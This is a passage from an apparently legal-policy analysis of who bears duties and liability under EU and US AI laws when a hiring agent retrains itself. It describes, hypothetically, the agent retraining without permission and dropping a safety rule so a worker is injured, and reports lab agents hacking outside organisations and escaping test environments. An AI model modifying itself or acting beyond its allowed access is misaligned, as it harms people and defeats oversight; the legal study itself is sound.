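Hacker and Holweg acknowledge that their full approach could be prohibitive for small firms, and suggest that those firms use templates and focus on the consequence review. They also want to replace the all-or-nothing choice between provider and non-provider. Substantial modifications would require a risk evaluation proportionate to the change, and minor ones only an internal review and some documentation. This graded approach would suit C better than the current rules, under which the same training run could give C either no model duties or nearly all of A's.

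The Commission favors a high, simple threshold largely because it gives companies certainty and limits their costs. A company can usually work out its training compute before it starts, without hiring experts to test the result. The Commission says in its FAQ that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", which lets most developers build on existing models without an excessive burden. Thousands of companies fine-tune models, and few of them could carry out a serious risk evaluation. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, went further in the consultation draft and assumed that no downstream modification at that time significantly changed systemic risk.

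That assumption is getting weaker as companies spend more on the later stages of training. Hacker and Holweg cite an estimate that 40 per cent of the compute used to train OpenAI's o1 model may have gone to training after pre-training. That would be two thirds of the amount used for pre-training, so a downstream company that used the same proportion to modify another company's model would be well over the threshold. The Commission expects the number of modifiers that become providers to grow, and describes its criterion as "primarily forward-looking".

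The final guidelines also omit a safeguard from the consultation draft. Under the draft, a modifier would have taken on the systemic-risk duties if its compute and the original model's compute together passed 10^25 FLOP, and it knew or could reasonably be expected to know the original figure. Hacker and Holweg supported this because it stopped companies from avoiding the duties by splitting the training between them. Without this safeguard, an agent could take a model trained with 9×10^24 FLOP, add 2×10^24 of its own, and produce a model above the systemic-risk threshold. The addition is 22 per cent of the original, so nobody would become the provider of the resulting model under the one-third test.

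### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce the general-purpose rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models, require a provider to reduce risks or recall a model, and impose fines. Providers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. National authorities have no such powers over model providers, so a problem with the retrained hiring agent could involve the Commission, which oversees the model, and, once the high-risk duties apply, a national authority, which oversees the system.

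The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU. He reports that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their additional duties. The AI Office has also opened a tool for complaints, another for whistleblowers, and a channel for reports from downstream providers. B builds on A's model, so it could use the downstream channel if A refused to supply the information it owes.

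The first major test of the rules concerns AI companies' own agents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations, and that it was uncertain whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment. The uncertainty arises because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. Nobody doubts which companies developed the models involved. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reported that the Commission was still questioning both companies in late November.

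None of these steps has clarified who is responsible for a model that retrains itself on a customer's computers. The Commission has committed to review the guidelines when experience or technology makes it necessary, and may amend or withdraw them, but it does not appear to have published a revision. It is at least following the technology. Uuk reports that on 16 November the AI Office briefed the Act's advisory forum on recent developments, including the automation of AI research. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* reports that the Commission has also consulted on detailed procedures for evaluating models and imposing fines. Those rules concern how the Commission deals with a provider, not how it identifies the provider.

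## Who is the manufacturer when a self-changed product causes harm

The AI Act assigns the work of testing and documenting the hiring agent, but it does not provide compensation for anyone the agent injures. In the EU, product liability law partly does so by requiring a manufacturer to pay for harm caused by a defective product, even if the manufacturer took every care. The previous rules, from 1985, left it unclear whether software was a product. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces them and expressly covers software.

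Under the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), a manufacturer is anyone who develops or produces a product, has someone else design or make it, or sells it under their own name. The recitals add that courts should treat providers under the AI Act as manufacturers. Firm B is therefore the manufacturer of the hiring agent on the day of sale.

### Which harms count

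Suppose the agent retrains itself, starts marking down older applicants and wrongly rejects a qualified shop assistant aged 56. The applicant has lost wages and probably suffered discrimination, but has no claim under the directive. The directive covers only death and personal injury, damage to property that is not used exclusively for work, and the loss or corruption of data that is not used for professional purposes. Under Recital 24, pure economic loss, privacy infringements and discrimination do not by themselves give rise to liability.

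Personal injury includes medically recognised harm to psychological health, so an applicant who became clinically depressed might try to claim. The claim would be hard to win, because a product is defective only if it lacks the safety the public can expect, and rejection is an ordinary risk of applying for a job. The applicant would do better to sue under national discrimination law, where liability does not depend on fault, according to Hacker and Holweg.

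In a variant of the case, the directive covers the harm. The agent also assigns new staff to jobs, and the version B sold kept anyone with a declared back injury away from heavy lifting. After weeks of nightly retraining, the agent stops doing this and sends a new employee with a bad back to unload lorries. The employee suffers a serious spinal injury.

### What "manufacturer's control" means

Manufacturers have traditionally answered such claims by arguing that the product was sound when they sold it. The directive keeps this defence for a manufacturer that can prove the defect probably did not exist at that time. But Article 11(2) removes the defence if the defect comes from software, a missing safety update or a substantial modification, and its source was within the manufacturer's control.

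Article 4(5) defines control in two parts. The first covers a manufacturer that modifies the product or supplies a component or update, or that authorises or consents to a third party doing so. The second covers a manufacturer that can supply software updates or upgrades, itself or through someone else. The article does not put "or" between the two parts, so a defendant might argue that control requires both. Recital 19 supports the opposite reading, since it treats the ability to supply updates as enough.

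The first part fits self-modification badly because B does not carry out the nightly retraining in any ordinary sense, and the agent is not a third party whose actions B could authorise. The second part avoids this problem because it does not depend on who made the change.

### If B can still update the agent

If B can send updates to C's copy, B is very likely liable to the injured employee. The retrained weights are software within B's control, so it does not help B that the defect appeared weeks after the sale. Recital 50 mentions defects that arise later from machine-learning algorithms. The employee does not have to show that the retraining was a substantial modification.

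B could still argue that scientific and technical knowledge while B controlled the agent was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, regardless of what B knew. The argument would probably fail, because running the retrained agent on a few invented applicants with back injuries would have revealed the defect.

C would probably not be a manufacturer. Under Article 8(2), a person who substantially modifies a product becomes its manufacturer only if they modify it outside the original manufacturer's control. C might still be liable as an employer under national law, but neither a C supervisor's carelessness nor B's contract with C could limit B's liability to the employee.

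### If B cannot update it

Now suppose B sold C a copy outright, with no support contract and no connection to C's computers. Sales like this may usually still meet the definition, because it refers only to the ability to supply updates, and most software companies could offer a customer a new version.

If B had no control over the product after the sale, it can argue that the defect arose later. The employee has a good reply, because a court must consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety. Recital 32 goes further and would keep a manufacturer liable for harmful behaviour if it designed the product "with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour". The employee can therefore argue that the defect was a design that let retraining remove a safety rule without any check, and that this design existed on the day of sale. This argument is weaker if the agent used an unrelated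 permission to install a training program that B did not supply.

C becomes a manufacturer if it substantially modifies the agent outside B's control and then supplies it or puts it into service. C keeps the agent for itself, so it would have to put it into service, which the directive defines as the first use of a product that was not previously on the market. The modified agent can meet that definition because recitals 39 and 40 treat a substantially modified product as a new one, which enters the market or service at the moment of the modification, including when the modification is "due to the continuous learning of an AI system".

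Recital 40 therefore settles when a self-changed product counts as new, but not who changed it. C must still be a person who "substantially modifies" the agent, and, as under the AI Act, it is not obvious that running the agent as B sold it is a modification. C could also be a manufacturer because it "produces a product" for its own use, but that reading would let claimants avoid the conditions in Article 8(2).

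The table shows the likely results for the injured employee, assuming that the retraining was a substantial modification.

| How the retraining came about | B can still supply updates | B cannot supply updates |
|---|---|---|
| B sold the agent with retraining switched on | B is liable | B is probably liable for an unsafe design |
| A manager at C set it up against B's instructions | B is probably liable; C instead, if a court reads "control" narrowly | C is liable, and B may be too if its design was unsafe |
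| Nobody foresaw it | B is liable | B is liable if its design was unsafe; otherwise perhaps nobody is |

Under the narrow reading in the second row, a court would examine whether B controlled that particular modification, not just whether B could still update the product. The directive's wording allows this reading, and a court may find it fairer when C has ignored B's instructions. If nobody is liable, as could happen in the bottom right-hand case, the directive lets member states compensate victims through public or private schemes but does not require them to.

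Firm A, which published the original weights, is unlikely to pay damages. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, and if that exemption applies, B is liable for any defect in the weights. If A published the weights as part of its business, it could be liable as the manufacturer of a component. But A could show that the weights did not have this defect when it released them, and it has no obvious control over C's copy.

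The employee does not have to explain how the retraining went wrong. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, a court must presume one once the employee shows that it is likely, although B can rebut the presumption. A court must also presume a defect if B fails to disclose relevant evidence it has. This second rule helps the employee less when only C has the logs, because the directive leaves disclosure by parties outside the lawsuit to national law.

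### When the rules start to apply

The directive covers products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026, and the 1985 rules still govern earlier ones. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) points out that a substantial modification or update after that date may bring an older product under the directive. If B sold a self-modifying agent on 1 December 2026 and it substantially modified itself on 1 March 2027, the new rules could apply from March.

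The same modification would restart the time limit for claims, which normally expire ten years after a product enters the market or service. In this example, the limit would move from December 2036 to March 2037. An agent that substantially changed itself every few years could keep B exposed to claims for as long as anyone used it. But gradual change might never restart the period if no single night's training counted as substantial.

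Member states have to put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. At the start of the year, CMS's *Transposition Time Updates* reported that the first member state had done so. By June, according to Jones Day, states including Germany, Finland, Czechia, Slovakia and Lithuania had published draft laws. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU’s New Product Liability Directive* found that many states were making no progress and that the published drafts already differed meaningfully, even though the directive mostly forbids stricter or looser national rules.

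Delay matters to victims because a person generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company. In a country without the new law, the injured employee would have to rely on the old law, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as the old wording allows.

### Whether the new provider should also be the new manufacturer

Hacker and Holweg propose a one-to-one match between the two laws, so that anyone who becomes a new provider under the AI Act by modifying a system or model also becomes its manufacturer. The directive's definition of substantial modification refers first to product safety rules and supplies its own test only if those rules set no threshold. Both the AI Act and the General Product Safety Regulation, which covers consumer products, could provide that threshold. Hacker and Holweg consider the AI Act the more specific law, so they would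 use its definition. The modifier would then be a manufacturer if it also met the other conditions in Article 8(2) of the directive.

Recital 39 gives the proposal some support, because it justifies the modifier's liability on the grounds that the modifier is already responsible for the product's compliance with safety rules. Giving liability and safety duties to the same party would also be simpler for companies. And since breaking a mandatory safety rule can create a presumption that the product is defective, it makes sense for the party with the safety duties to be liable.

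However, the proposed match can determine only who becomes a manufacturer, not who stops being one, because the two laws have different purposes. The AI Act assigns duties before any harm occurs, and it works best if one party knows that it has to do the testing. This is why B stops being the provider of C's copy when C takes over. A victim is better off with several parties to sue, and the directive makes everyone who is liable for the same damage jointly responsible for it. Nothing in Article 8(2) releases the first manufacturer when a second one appears. If C's manager orders the retraining, B may lose its AI Act duties for that copy and still owe the injured employee money for an unsafe design.

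If C orders a substantial modification while B can still supply updates, C becomes the provider under the AI Act but probably not the manufacturer under the directive. Hacker and Holweg allow for this by referring to the other conditions in Article 8(2), and in a footnote to their examples they assume that the original provider has lost control of the modified model. But so much commercial software receives updates that this exception could cover most cases.

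One proposal would divide liability according to causation. If the original model does not produce the harmful output in a statistically significant number of tests, only the party that modified it is liable. This works for a company that fine-tunes someone else's model on bad data. In the case of the injured employee, the version B sold would pass the test, because it kept people with back injuries away from lifting, and there may be no separate modifier to blame. B would then avoid liability even though it built the agent to retrain itself, which is hard to reconcile with recital 32.

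The AI Act's definition is also hard to apply to agents sold before December 2027, because it compares a change with the provider's initial conformity assessment, which B does not have to carry out until then. For those agents, a court might have to use the directive's own test, which is close to the Blue Guide's and so also requires the hazard to change or the risk to rise.

For general-purpose models, the result also depends on which AI Act test a court borrows. A small but dangerous round of fine-tuning would not create a new manufacturer under the Commission's one-third compute threshold, but it could under Hacker and Holweg's hybrid test. The two laws could reasonably share a definition of substantial modification, but courts should decide separately who has to compensate the victim.

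### The AI LEAD Act in the United States

The *AI LEAD Act*, a bill that Senators Durbin and Hawley introduced in the U.S. Senate in September 2025, would create a federal right to sue over harm from AI systems. The harms it covers include financial and reputational injury, so the wrongly rejected applicant, who has no claim under the EU directive, could seek lost wages.

The bill defines a developer as a person who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" an AI system, whether for their own use or for someone else's. A deployer is a person who uses or operates one, and the same person can be both. Because the definition includes anyone who "owns" a system, C could count as a developer merely by buying a copy. Under a separate protection, a deployer that licenses a system is not liable merely for owning or using it, so C might be safer licensing the system than buying it.

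Under section 102, a deployer is liable as a developer if it substantially modifies the system or causes harm by intentionally misusing it. A substantial modification is a deliberate change by a deployer that alters the system's purpose, function, design or use, and that the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated. Changes that only reduce risk do not count.

These definitions deal with self-modification more clearly than the EU's. If nobody at C ordered the nightly retraining, then C, the deployer, made no deliberate change, so there was no substantial modification to make it liable as a developer. If a manager at C ordered the promotion module and B had not anticipated it, C would be liable as a developer. If the agent wrote the module and the manager later used the module's scores, knowing that B had sold the agent only for hiring, C might be liable for intentional misuse.

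A claim against B could still fail. The bill imposes strict liability only if the system was defective and unreasonably dangerous when it was sold or distributed, and a design claim usually requires proof that the developer could have adopted a reasonable alternative design. Unlike EU law, the bill has no rule that keeps a manufacturer liable for later defects in software it controls. The applicant would therefore have to argue that unchecked retraining was itself a design defect, and that B could have sold an agent with a fixed test for each new version. The bill's definition of design supports this argument because it includes unexpected skills or behaviours that appear in the system.

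The bill also protects victims when B is insolvent or outside the court's jurisdiction. C may then have to pay everything B would have owed, even if C did nothing wrong. C could claim the money back from B, but that claim would be worth little if B were bankrupt. If B is in court and can pay, the court must dismiss C from the case on request unless C modified or misused the agent.

In June 2026, BillTrack50's *US S2937* listed the bill as still in committee, where it had been since its introduction. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. Representative Lori Trahan has since proposed the CLAIM Act, which would lower the barriers to third-party lawsuits against the companies that develop AI, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy have also since introduced a bill on hacking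 by AI agents. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) describes it as imposing criminal and civil liability on both developers and operators.

Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Hawley planned to make AI firms liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. Under that division, a court could judge B on how much freedom it gave the agent to change itself and C on how it ran the agent, without deciding which of them made a particular change.

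## California's frontier law and the company that "trained" the model

While Congress debates liability, California already has a law for companies that train the largest models. Whether it applies depends on who trained a model and how much computing they used, and the hiring agent's reinforcement learning run (change 4) makes both hard to determine. The run adds 1.2×10^25 FLOP to the 9×10^25 that firm A used. The total of 1.02×10^26 is 2 per cent above California's threshold of 10^26, although no single party used that much.

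An earlier bill, *SB 1047* (2024), which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, had a separate rule for fine-tuning. It would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost of over $100 million. A company that fine-tuned one of these models would have become a developer too if it used more than 3×10^25 FLOP and spent more than $10 million. If it used less computing than that, its version would have been a "covered model derivative", and the original developer would have had to take reasonable care to keep derivatives from posing an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similarly grave harm.

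SB 1047 came closer to dealing with self-modification than the law that replaced it. It would have required a developer to describe, before training a model, how its tests addressed the possibility that someone could use the model to modify models or create another large model. Giving a model new tools would also have counted as a modification.

Even so, the bill would probably not have covered the hiring agent. The bill's fine-tuning rule applied only to models above 10^26 FLOP, and A's model is below that. If A had used 1.1×10^26 FLOP, the retrained copy would have been a derivative, because the agent's run used less than 3×10^25 FLOP, and A would have had to guard against its risks. The 3×10^25 threshold is a third of the compute A used in the scenario, so the EU's one-third test sets the same threshold for A's model.

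### Whose computing counts

In September 2025, Newsom signed a successor bill, the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), which has been in force since January 2026 and has no separate threshold for fine-tuning. It concerns catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A retailer's hiring agent is unlikely to cause such a catastrophe, but the definitions apply whatever job the model does.

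Under SB 53, a frontier model is a broadly capable model that took more than 10^26 FLOP to train. The count includes the original training run and any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes that "the developer applies" to an earlier model. The Future of Privacy Forum's explainer, *California's SB 53*, describes this count as cumulative. If only the model's total mattered, the retrained hiring agent would contain a frontier model.

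But the duties apply to a frontier developer, which the Legislature defined as "a person who has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model". The definition also requires that "the person has used, or intends to use" enough computing for that model to meet the threshold. A used 9×10^25 FLOP and C used at most 1.2×10^25, both below the threshold. Under this wording, the model may therefore be a frontier model without having a frontier developer.

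The phrase "the developer applies" supports that result. A modification counts towards the total when the developer makes it, and A did not make this one. A stranger who downloads A's weights and trains them further therefore can't turn A into a frontier developer. This is sensible for a company that publishes weights, since it can't know what thousands of users add.

There is a respectable argument that C should count instead. *More on SB 53*, a newsletter post from the bill's final weeks in the Legislature, argued that companies which fine-tune someone else's model have no obligations under the bill. A reader commented that they could not find this in the text. The reader pointed out that the bill includes the original training run in the count, and asked why that run would not count for whoever does the fine-tuning. On that view, A's 9×10^25 FLOP count toward C's total, which rises to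 1.02×10^26 and makes C a frontier developer.

The reader has a point about the wording, because the phrase "the developer applies" most naturally limits only the later modifications, not the original training run. SB 53 also directs courts to interpret it liberally, in line with its purposes.

However, this reading makes the words "the person has used" nearly redundant, and its results are hard to accept. Suppose a company publishes a model that took 2×10^26 FLOP to train, and a shoe shop spends $1,400 fine-tuning it for one night. The shop would become a frontier developer, which is hard to reconcile with the Legislature's stated wish to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". The newsletter's reading is more convincing but slightly too broad, because a company that adds more than 10^26 FLOP of its own to somebody else's model appears to meet the definition. At the chip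 prices assumed earlier, that would cost about $139 million.

Counting the compute that the agent used to generate its own training data would not make C a frontier developer. SB 53 has no detailed rule on whether to count it, although "computing for" reinforcement learning could well include it. If the agent generated ten tokens for each one it trained on, as in the earlier EU example, its run would come to 5.2×10^25 FLOP. That would raise the model's total to 1.42×10^26, but C itself would have used only about half of the compute required.

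### Who "initiated" a run that an agent started

Read together with "intends to use", the phrase "initiated the training of" probably serves to cover a developer whose large training run has begun but has not yet passed the computing threshold. It might also cover a company that has a contractor do the training. The phrase could be read as covering whoever set the agent going, but that seems less likely to be its purpose.

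SB 53 does not define "person". SB 1047 did, with a list of individuals, companies and other organisations that did not include software and ended with any "group of persons acting in concert". That last item could have allowed a court to treat two companies as one if they had agreed to split a training run. SB 53 has nothing similar, and it mentions affiliated companies only in its rules for measuring revenue. In any case, A and C have no agreement.

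Who initiated the training would matter if the agent's run were ten times larger. Suppose the agent decides by itself to use 1.2×10^26 FLOP, and C doesn't notice the bill. The definition requires the same person to have trained the model, or initiated its training, and to have used the computing power. B arguably initiated the run by writing the software that started it, but B used no computing power. C used the computing power, on machines it rented, but may not have trained or initiated anything in the ordinary sense of those words. A court would probably find that a company that pays for a run on machines it rents has "trained" the model, because otherwise a frontier-scale run would have no developer.

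Even then, because no person intended to use that much computing, C would become a frontier developer only once the agent had actually used it, about five sixths of the way through the run. A company that intends to use that much qualifies from the first day.

If C did qualify, its duties would depend on its size. A frontier developer of any size must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. A large one, with more than $500 million in annual revenue including its affiliates, must also publish a safety framework and regularly send the state summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. That revenue need not come from AI. *More on SB 53* cites a count of about 9,100 American companies, including retailers, with sales above that amount in 2024. Civil penalties of up to $1 million per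 violation apply only to large developers, so the Attorney General could not fine a small retailer that failed to meet its duties.

Under SB 53, one kind of critical safety incident is an unauthorised modification of a frontier model's weights that results in bodily injury. The case of the worker with the back injury comes close to that description, because the agent retrains itself without permission and then sends the worker to unload lorries. But only a frontier developer has to report an incident, and only for its own frontier models. If nobody qualifies as one, the state would have to rely on a report from a member of the public, which SB 53 allows but does not require.

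### Where California and the EU part ways

The European Commission compares a modifier's compute with the original model's. California sets a fixed threshold and, on the more convincing reading, applies it to each company's own compute. The two tests give different results for several versions of the same run. The table counts only the FLOP shown and assumes that the modifier knows the original model's figure.

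| Who adds training, and how much | New frontier developer in California? | New model provider in the EU? |
|---|---|---|
| A adds 1.2×10^25 to its own model | Yes, A | No; A is already the provider |
| C adds 1.2×10^25 to A's model | Probably nobody | Nobody |
| C adds 4×10^25 to A's model | Probably nobody | C |
| C adds 1.1×10^26 to a model that took 6×10^26 | C | Nobody, since the addition is under a third |

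In the first two rows, whether the law applies depends on who carries out the training. The same run on the same weights brings A under California's law if A does it, but probably brings nobody under it if C's agent does. A company could exploit this by stopping at 9.9×10^25 FLOP, publishing the weights, and letting its customers' agents do the rest of the training.

In the last row, California's rule is stricter than the EU's, contrary to the usual assumption. For any original model above 3×10^26 FLOP, the EU's threshold of a third of the original compute is more than 10^26, so a modifier reaches California's threshold first. A practical advantage of the Californian approach is that C needs only its own computing bills and doesn't have to find out how much compute A used.

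### When a modified model needs a new report

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. The report includes details such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments.

*More on SB 53* objected that this does not specify who must have made the modification. If an unrelated company substantially altered a model, the original developer might have to update its report, even though it might not know about the change or be able to get information from whoever made it. If the weights were published, the modifier could be anonymous. The newsletter proposed adding a sentence to clarify that modifications by unaffiliated third parties create no new obligations for the original developer. The enacted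 law does not contain that sentence.

The objection seems to have drawn little direct reply, but the text of SB 53 provides a fairly good one. The duty applies to a frontier developer that is "deploying" the modified version, and to deploy a model means making it available to a third party. When C's agent retrains A's model on C's computers, A makes nothing available to anyone. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* lends some support to this reading, since the law firm interprets SB 53, unlike SB 1047, as imposing no downstream liability on developers. An explicit sentence on this point would still have been useful, because it would have saved companies legal fees.

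The objection is stronger when the original developer hosts the modified versions. Suppose a frontier developer keeps its weights on its own servers and lets customers' agents fine-tune them there. If it then offers those versions to other customers, it is deploying models that a customer's agent modified, and it probably owes a report for each version that differs substantially.

C would not have to produce a report even if it were a frontier developer, because it uses the retrained model itself and does not make it available to any third party. SB 53 therefore does not cover deployment on a customer's own machines, where an agent can change most freely, except through a large developer's summaries of internal risks.

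Most changes to a scaffold would not require a report either, because the reporting duty refers to a modified version of a model. But under SB 1047, a copy of a large model with new tools would have counted as a derivative.

SB 53 lets large developers decide for themselves what "substantially modified" means. Their published frameworks must describe how they determine when a model has changed enough to need a new report, but the law sets no minimum. This makes some sense, because developers know their models better than legislators do and can revise a definition faster than a legislature can amend a law. But two companies could make the same change and only one would have to issue a new report.

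The choice matters most for gradual change. A large developer might let a model trained with 2×10^26 FLOP retrain itself with 10^21 FLOP every night and serve the new version to customers each morning. If its framework required a new report only once the added compute reached a tenth of the original, the next report would be due in about 55 years. A definition based on the model's capabilities might require one next week, but only if somebody tested the model often enough to notice the change. A framework could combine the two, for example by requiring tests at fixed intervals and comparing every version with the one in the last published report.

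A large developer has a reason to keep its definition loose, because the Attorney General can seek a penalty when a company fails to comply with its own framework, and a precise promise is easier to break than a vague one. The company also faces some public pressure to be precise, since if it materially changes its framework, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

Smaller frontier developers must also report on substantially modified versions, but they do not have to publish a framework, so neither the state nor the company has to define "substantially modified" for them.

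### Capable models below the line

The 10^26 threshold now misses many capable models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* on 4 December 2026, with figures on how the company's models have improved in pretraining. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) highlights the disclosure that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train.

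According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong forum post, a later clarification confirmed that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining. This matters because SB 53 also counts those stages. Another user replied that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more, which seems right.

Anthropic remains a frontier developer if even one of its models was trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. But the main duties concern frontier models, so Anthropic would not have to publish a transparency report for a Claude model below that threshold. SB 53 encourages but does not require developers to report safety incidents involving smaller models. Anthropic supported the bill, and nothing suggests that it keeps its models small to avoid the law. Better training methods have let developers get more capability from the same amount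 of computing.

For the hiring agent, this means that A's model, at 9×10^25 FLOP, could be about as capable as leading models of 2026 while A has no duties under California's law. Exceeding the threshold by 2 per cent is therefore very weak evidence of how dangerous the retrained version is. A regulator who wanted to know whether the retraining run mattered would learn more by testing the model before and after it.

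Lowering the threshold would cover more of these models, but it could also burden smaller developers and favour richer ones. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, raised this objection to a proposed safety cutoff of 10^25 FLOP. Sacks put leading models at about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times higher. Anthropic's disclosure suggests that many strong models used far less compute than that.

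If California lowered its threshold to 10^25 FLOP and kept the rest of its wording, A would be a frontier developer from the start. C might become one too, because the agent's run of 1.2×10^25 FLOP would exceed the threshold even without counting A's original training. The lower threshold would therefore close the gap for this run, but not for nightly fine-tuning, which would take about 27 years to use 10^25 FLOP.

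### Changes under discussion in California

California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* gives 1 January 2027 as the first deadline. Only the Legislature can adopt the changes. Lawmakers removed a provision that would have let the Attorney General change by regulation which developers the law covers, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 53* (2025).

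SB 53 requires the department to consider whether a person can work out, before training starts, that the law will apply. The department must also favour definitions that outsiders can verify. The first aim is hard to meet when a system starts its own training run, because the person responsible may learn of the run only afterwards. A simple amendment could require a company to count all training on computers it owns or rents, whether or not anyone ordered it. This would settle who used the computing in C's case, and outsiders could check cloud providers' invoices. But each company would still have its own total, so the split between A and C would remain.

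*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment on implementing SB 53, lists which companies to cover as one of California's early choices. It also identifies recursive self-improvement, meaning AI fully automating AI research and development, as a new challenge for the state.

The governor's office goes further in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, an announcement from 18 November 2026. It recommends baseline standards for all AI companies, independent testing throughout training and deployment, and a state power to order an emergency shutdown. It also recommends a power to cap the "development and use" of recursive self-improvement, which it describes as a model designing its own successor without human input.

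These recommendations are not law. If they became law, the inclusion of "use" could matter a great deal to C, because a cap on use could apply to the retailer that ran the agent without anyone having to settle which firm developed the retrained model, a dispute that a cap on development alone would raise. Standards for every AI company would also make the 10^26 line less important, though somebody would still have to decide whether a shoe retailer with a self-training agent is an AI company.

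### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups them with California's as laws built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, and Singer and colleagues describe SB 53 as their inspiration. How such laws apply to the hiring agent depends on how they count training. If a state counts only the computing each company used, its law has the same gap as California's. C would be responsible under a law that adds up all the training a model has received and assigns the total to whoever trained it last.

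New York's lawmakers at first set a threshold based on spending instead. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that preceded the governor's signature covered only developers that had spent at least $100 million on computing. At the prices assumed here, A's original training cost about $125 million and the agent's run about $17 million, so that version could have covered A on spending, but not C. The governor and legislature could still negotiate changes before signing, so that version is a poor guide to the law now in force.

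One advantage of a spending test for self-modification is that a retailer may not know how many FLOP its agent has used, but it knows what it paid. A spending test has the same weakness as California's compute test, because it measures each company separately. Two companies that each spend $60 million on the same model would both stay below a $100 million threshold, whether they planned it that way or one company's agent carried on where the other company had stopped.

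## Federal bills that tie duties to the size of the company

Congress is considering a version of the spending test that New York's lawmakers first passed. Two texts in the U.S. House of Representatives, both written by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, keep California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP but make most duties depend on the size of the company. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) is a discussion draft from June that also covers schools, jobs and cybersecurity. The Future of Privacy Forum, in *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, considers the draft's rules on frontier models the most important part for many developers and deployers. In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised version of those rules as a separate bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

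### What changed between June and July

| Term | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | An entity that has "trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model" and had over $50 million in revenue the year before | The same phrase, followed by "using a quantity of computing power" that meets the frontier threshold; no minimum revenue |
| Frontier model | Over 10^26 FLOP, including later training that "the developer of such model applies to such model" | Over 10^26 FLOP, including later training that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model" |
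| Deploy | Make a frontier model available "to a third party for utilization, modification, copying, or combination with other software" | Almost the same, with "in interstate or foreign commerce" added |
| Internal use | Not defined; a large developer's safety framework must cover risk from "internal utilization" | Not defined; a large developer must normally report every three months on risks from "internal use" |
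| Substantial modification | "a significant change in how such model is deployed" that makes a risk assessment necessary | The same |
| Material modification | "a significant change in the assessment, mitigation, or management" carried out under a safety framework | "a significant change to such framework" |

A material modification is therefore a change to a company's safety framework, the document that sets out how it manages catastrophic risk, so an agent does not make a material modification by retraining itself.

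The term for changes to a model, "substantial modification", also fits self-modification poorly. Both texts give as examples enabling a new fine-tuning capability, releasing weights and adding a feature. Nightly retraining changes the model but not necessarily how the company deploys it. A company could serve a self-retraining model for years without owing a new report, unless the retraining added something that counted as a feature. The June draft would have allowed the Secretary of Commerce to set criteria for such cases. The FRONTIER Act requires a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, to set them within 180 days.

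The FRONTIER Act's new wording on developers may matter more. California's SB 53 covers a person only if "the person has used, or intends to use" enough computing power, but the FRONTIER Act has no such phrase. The Act counts the original training run plus whatever the developer adds to "a preceding foundation model", which describes quite well what retailer C's agent does to firm A's model. The argument that A's computing counts towards C's total is weak under California's law but stronger under the Act. If a court accepted it, the agent's large run would make C a frontier developer. A court could also read "using a quantity of computing power" as referring only to what C itself used, in which case nobody would be a frontier developer.

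The broad reading has the same drawback as in California, because one night of fine-tuning could turn a small business into a frontier developer. The June draft's revenue minimum would have exempted most small businesses, but the FRONTIER Act removes it.

### Three tiers of developer

The FRONTIER Act makes up for the missing minimum by giving small developers few duties. It counts revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months, including those of affiliated companies. Developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers above theirs in this table.

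| Tier | Revenue | AI spending | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Publish a report before deploying a new or substantially modified frontier model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
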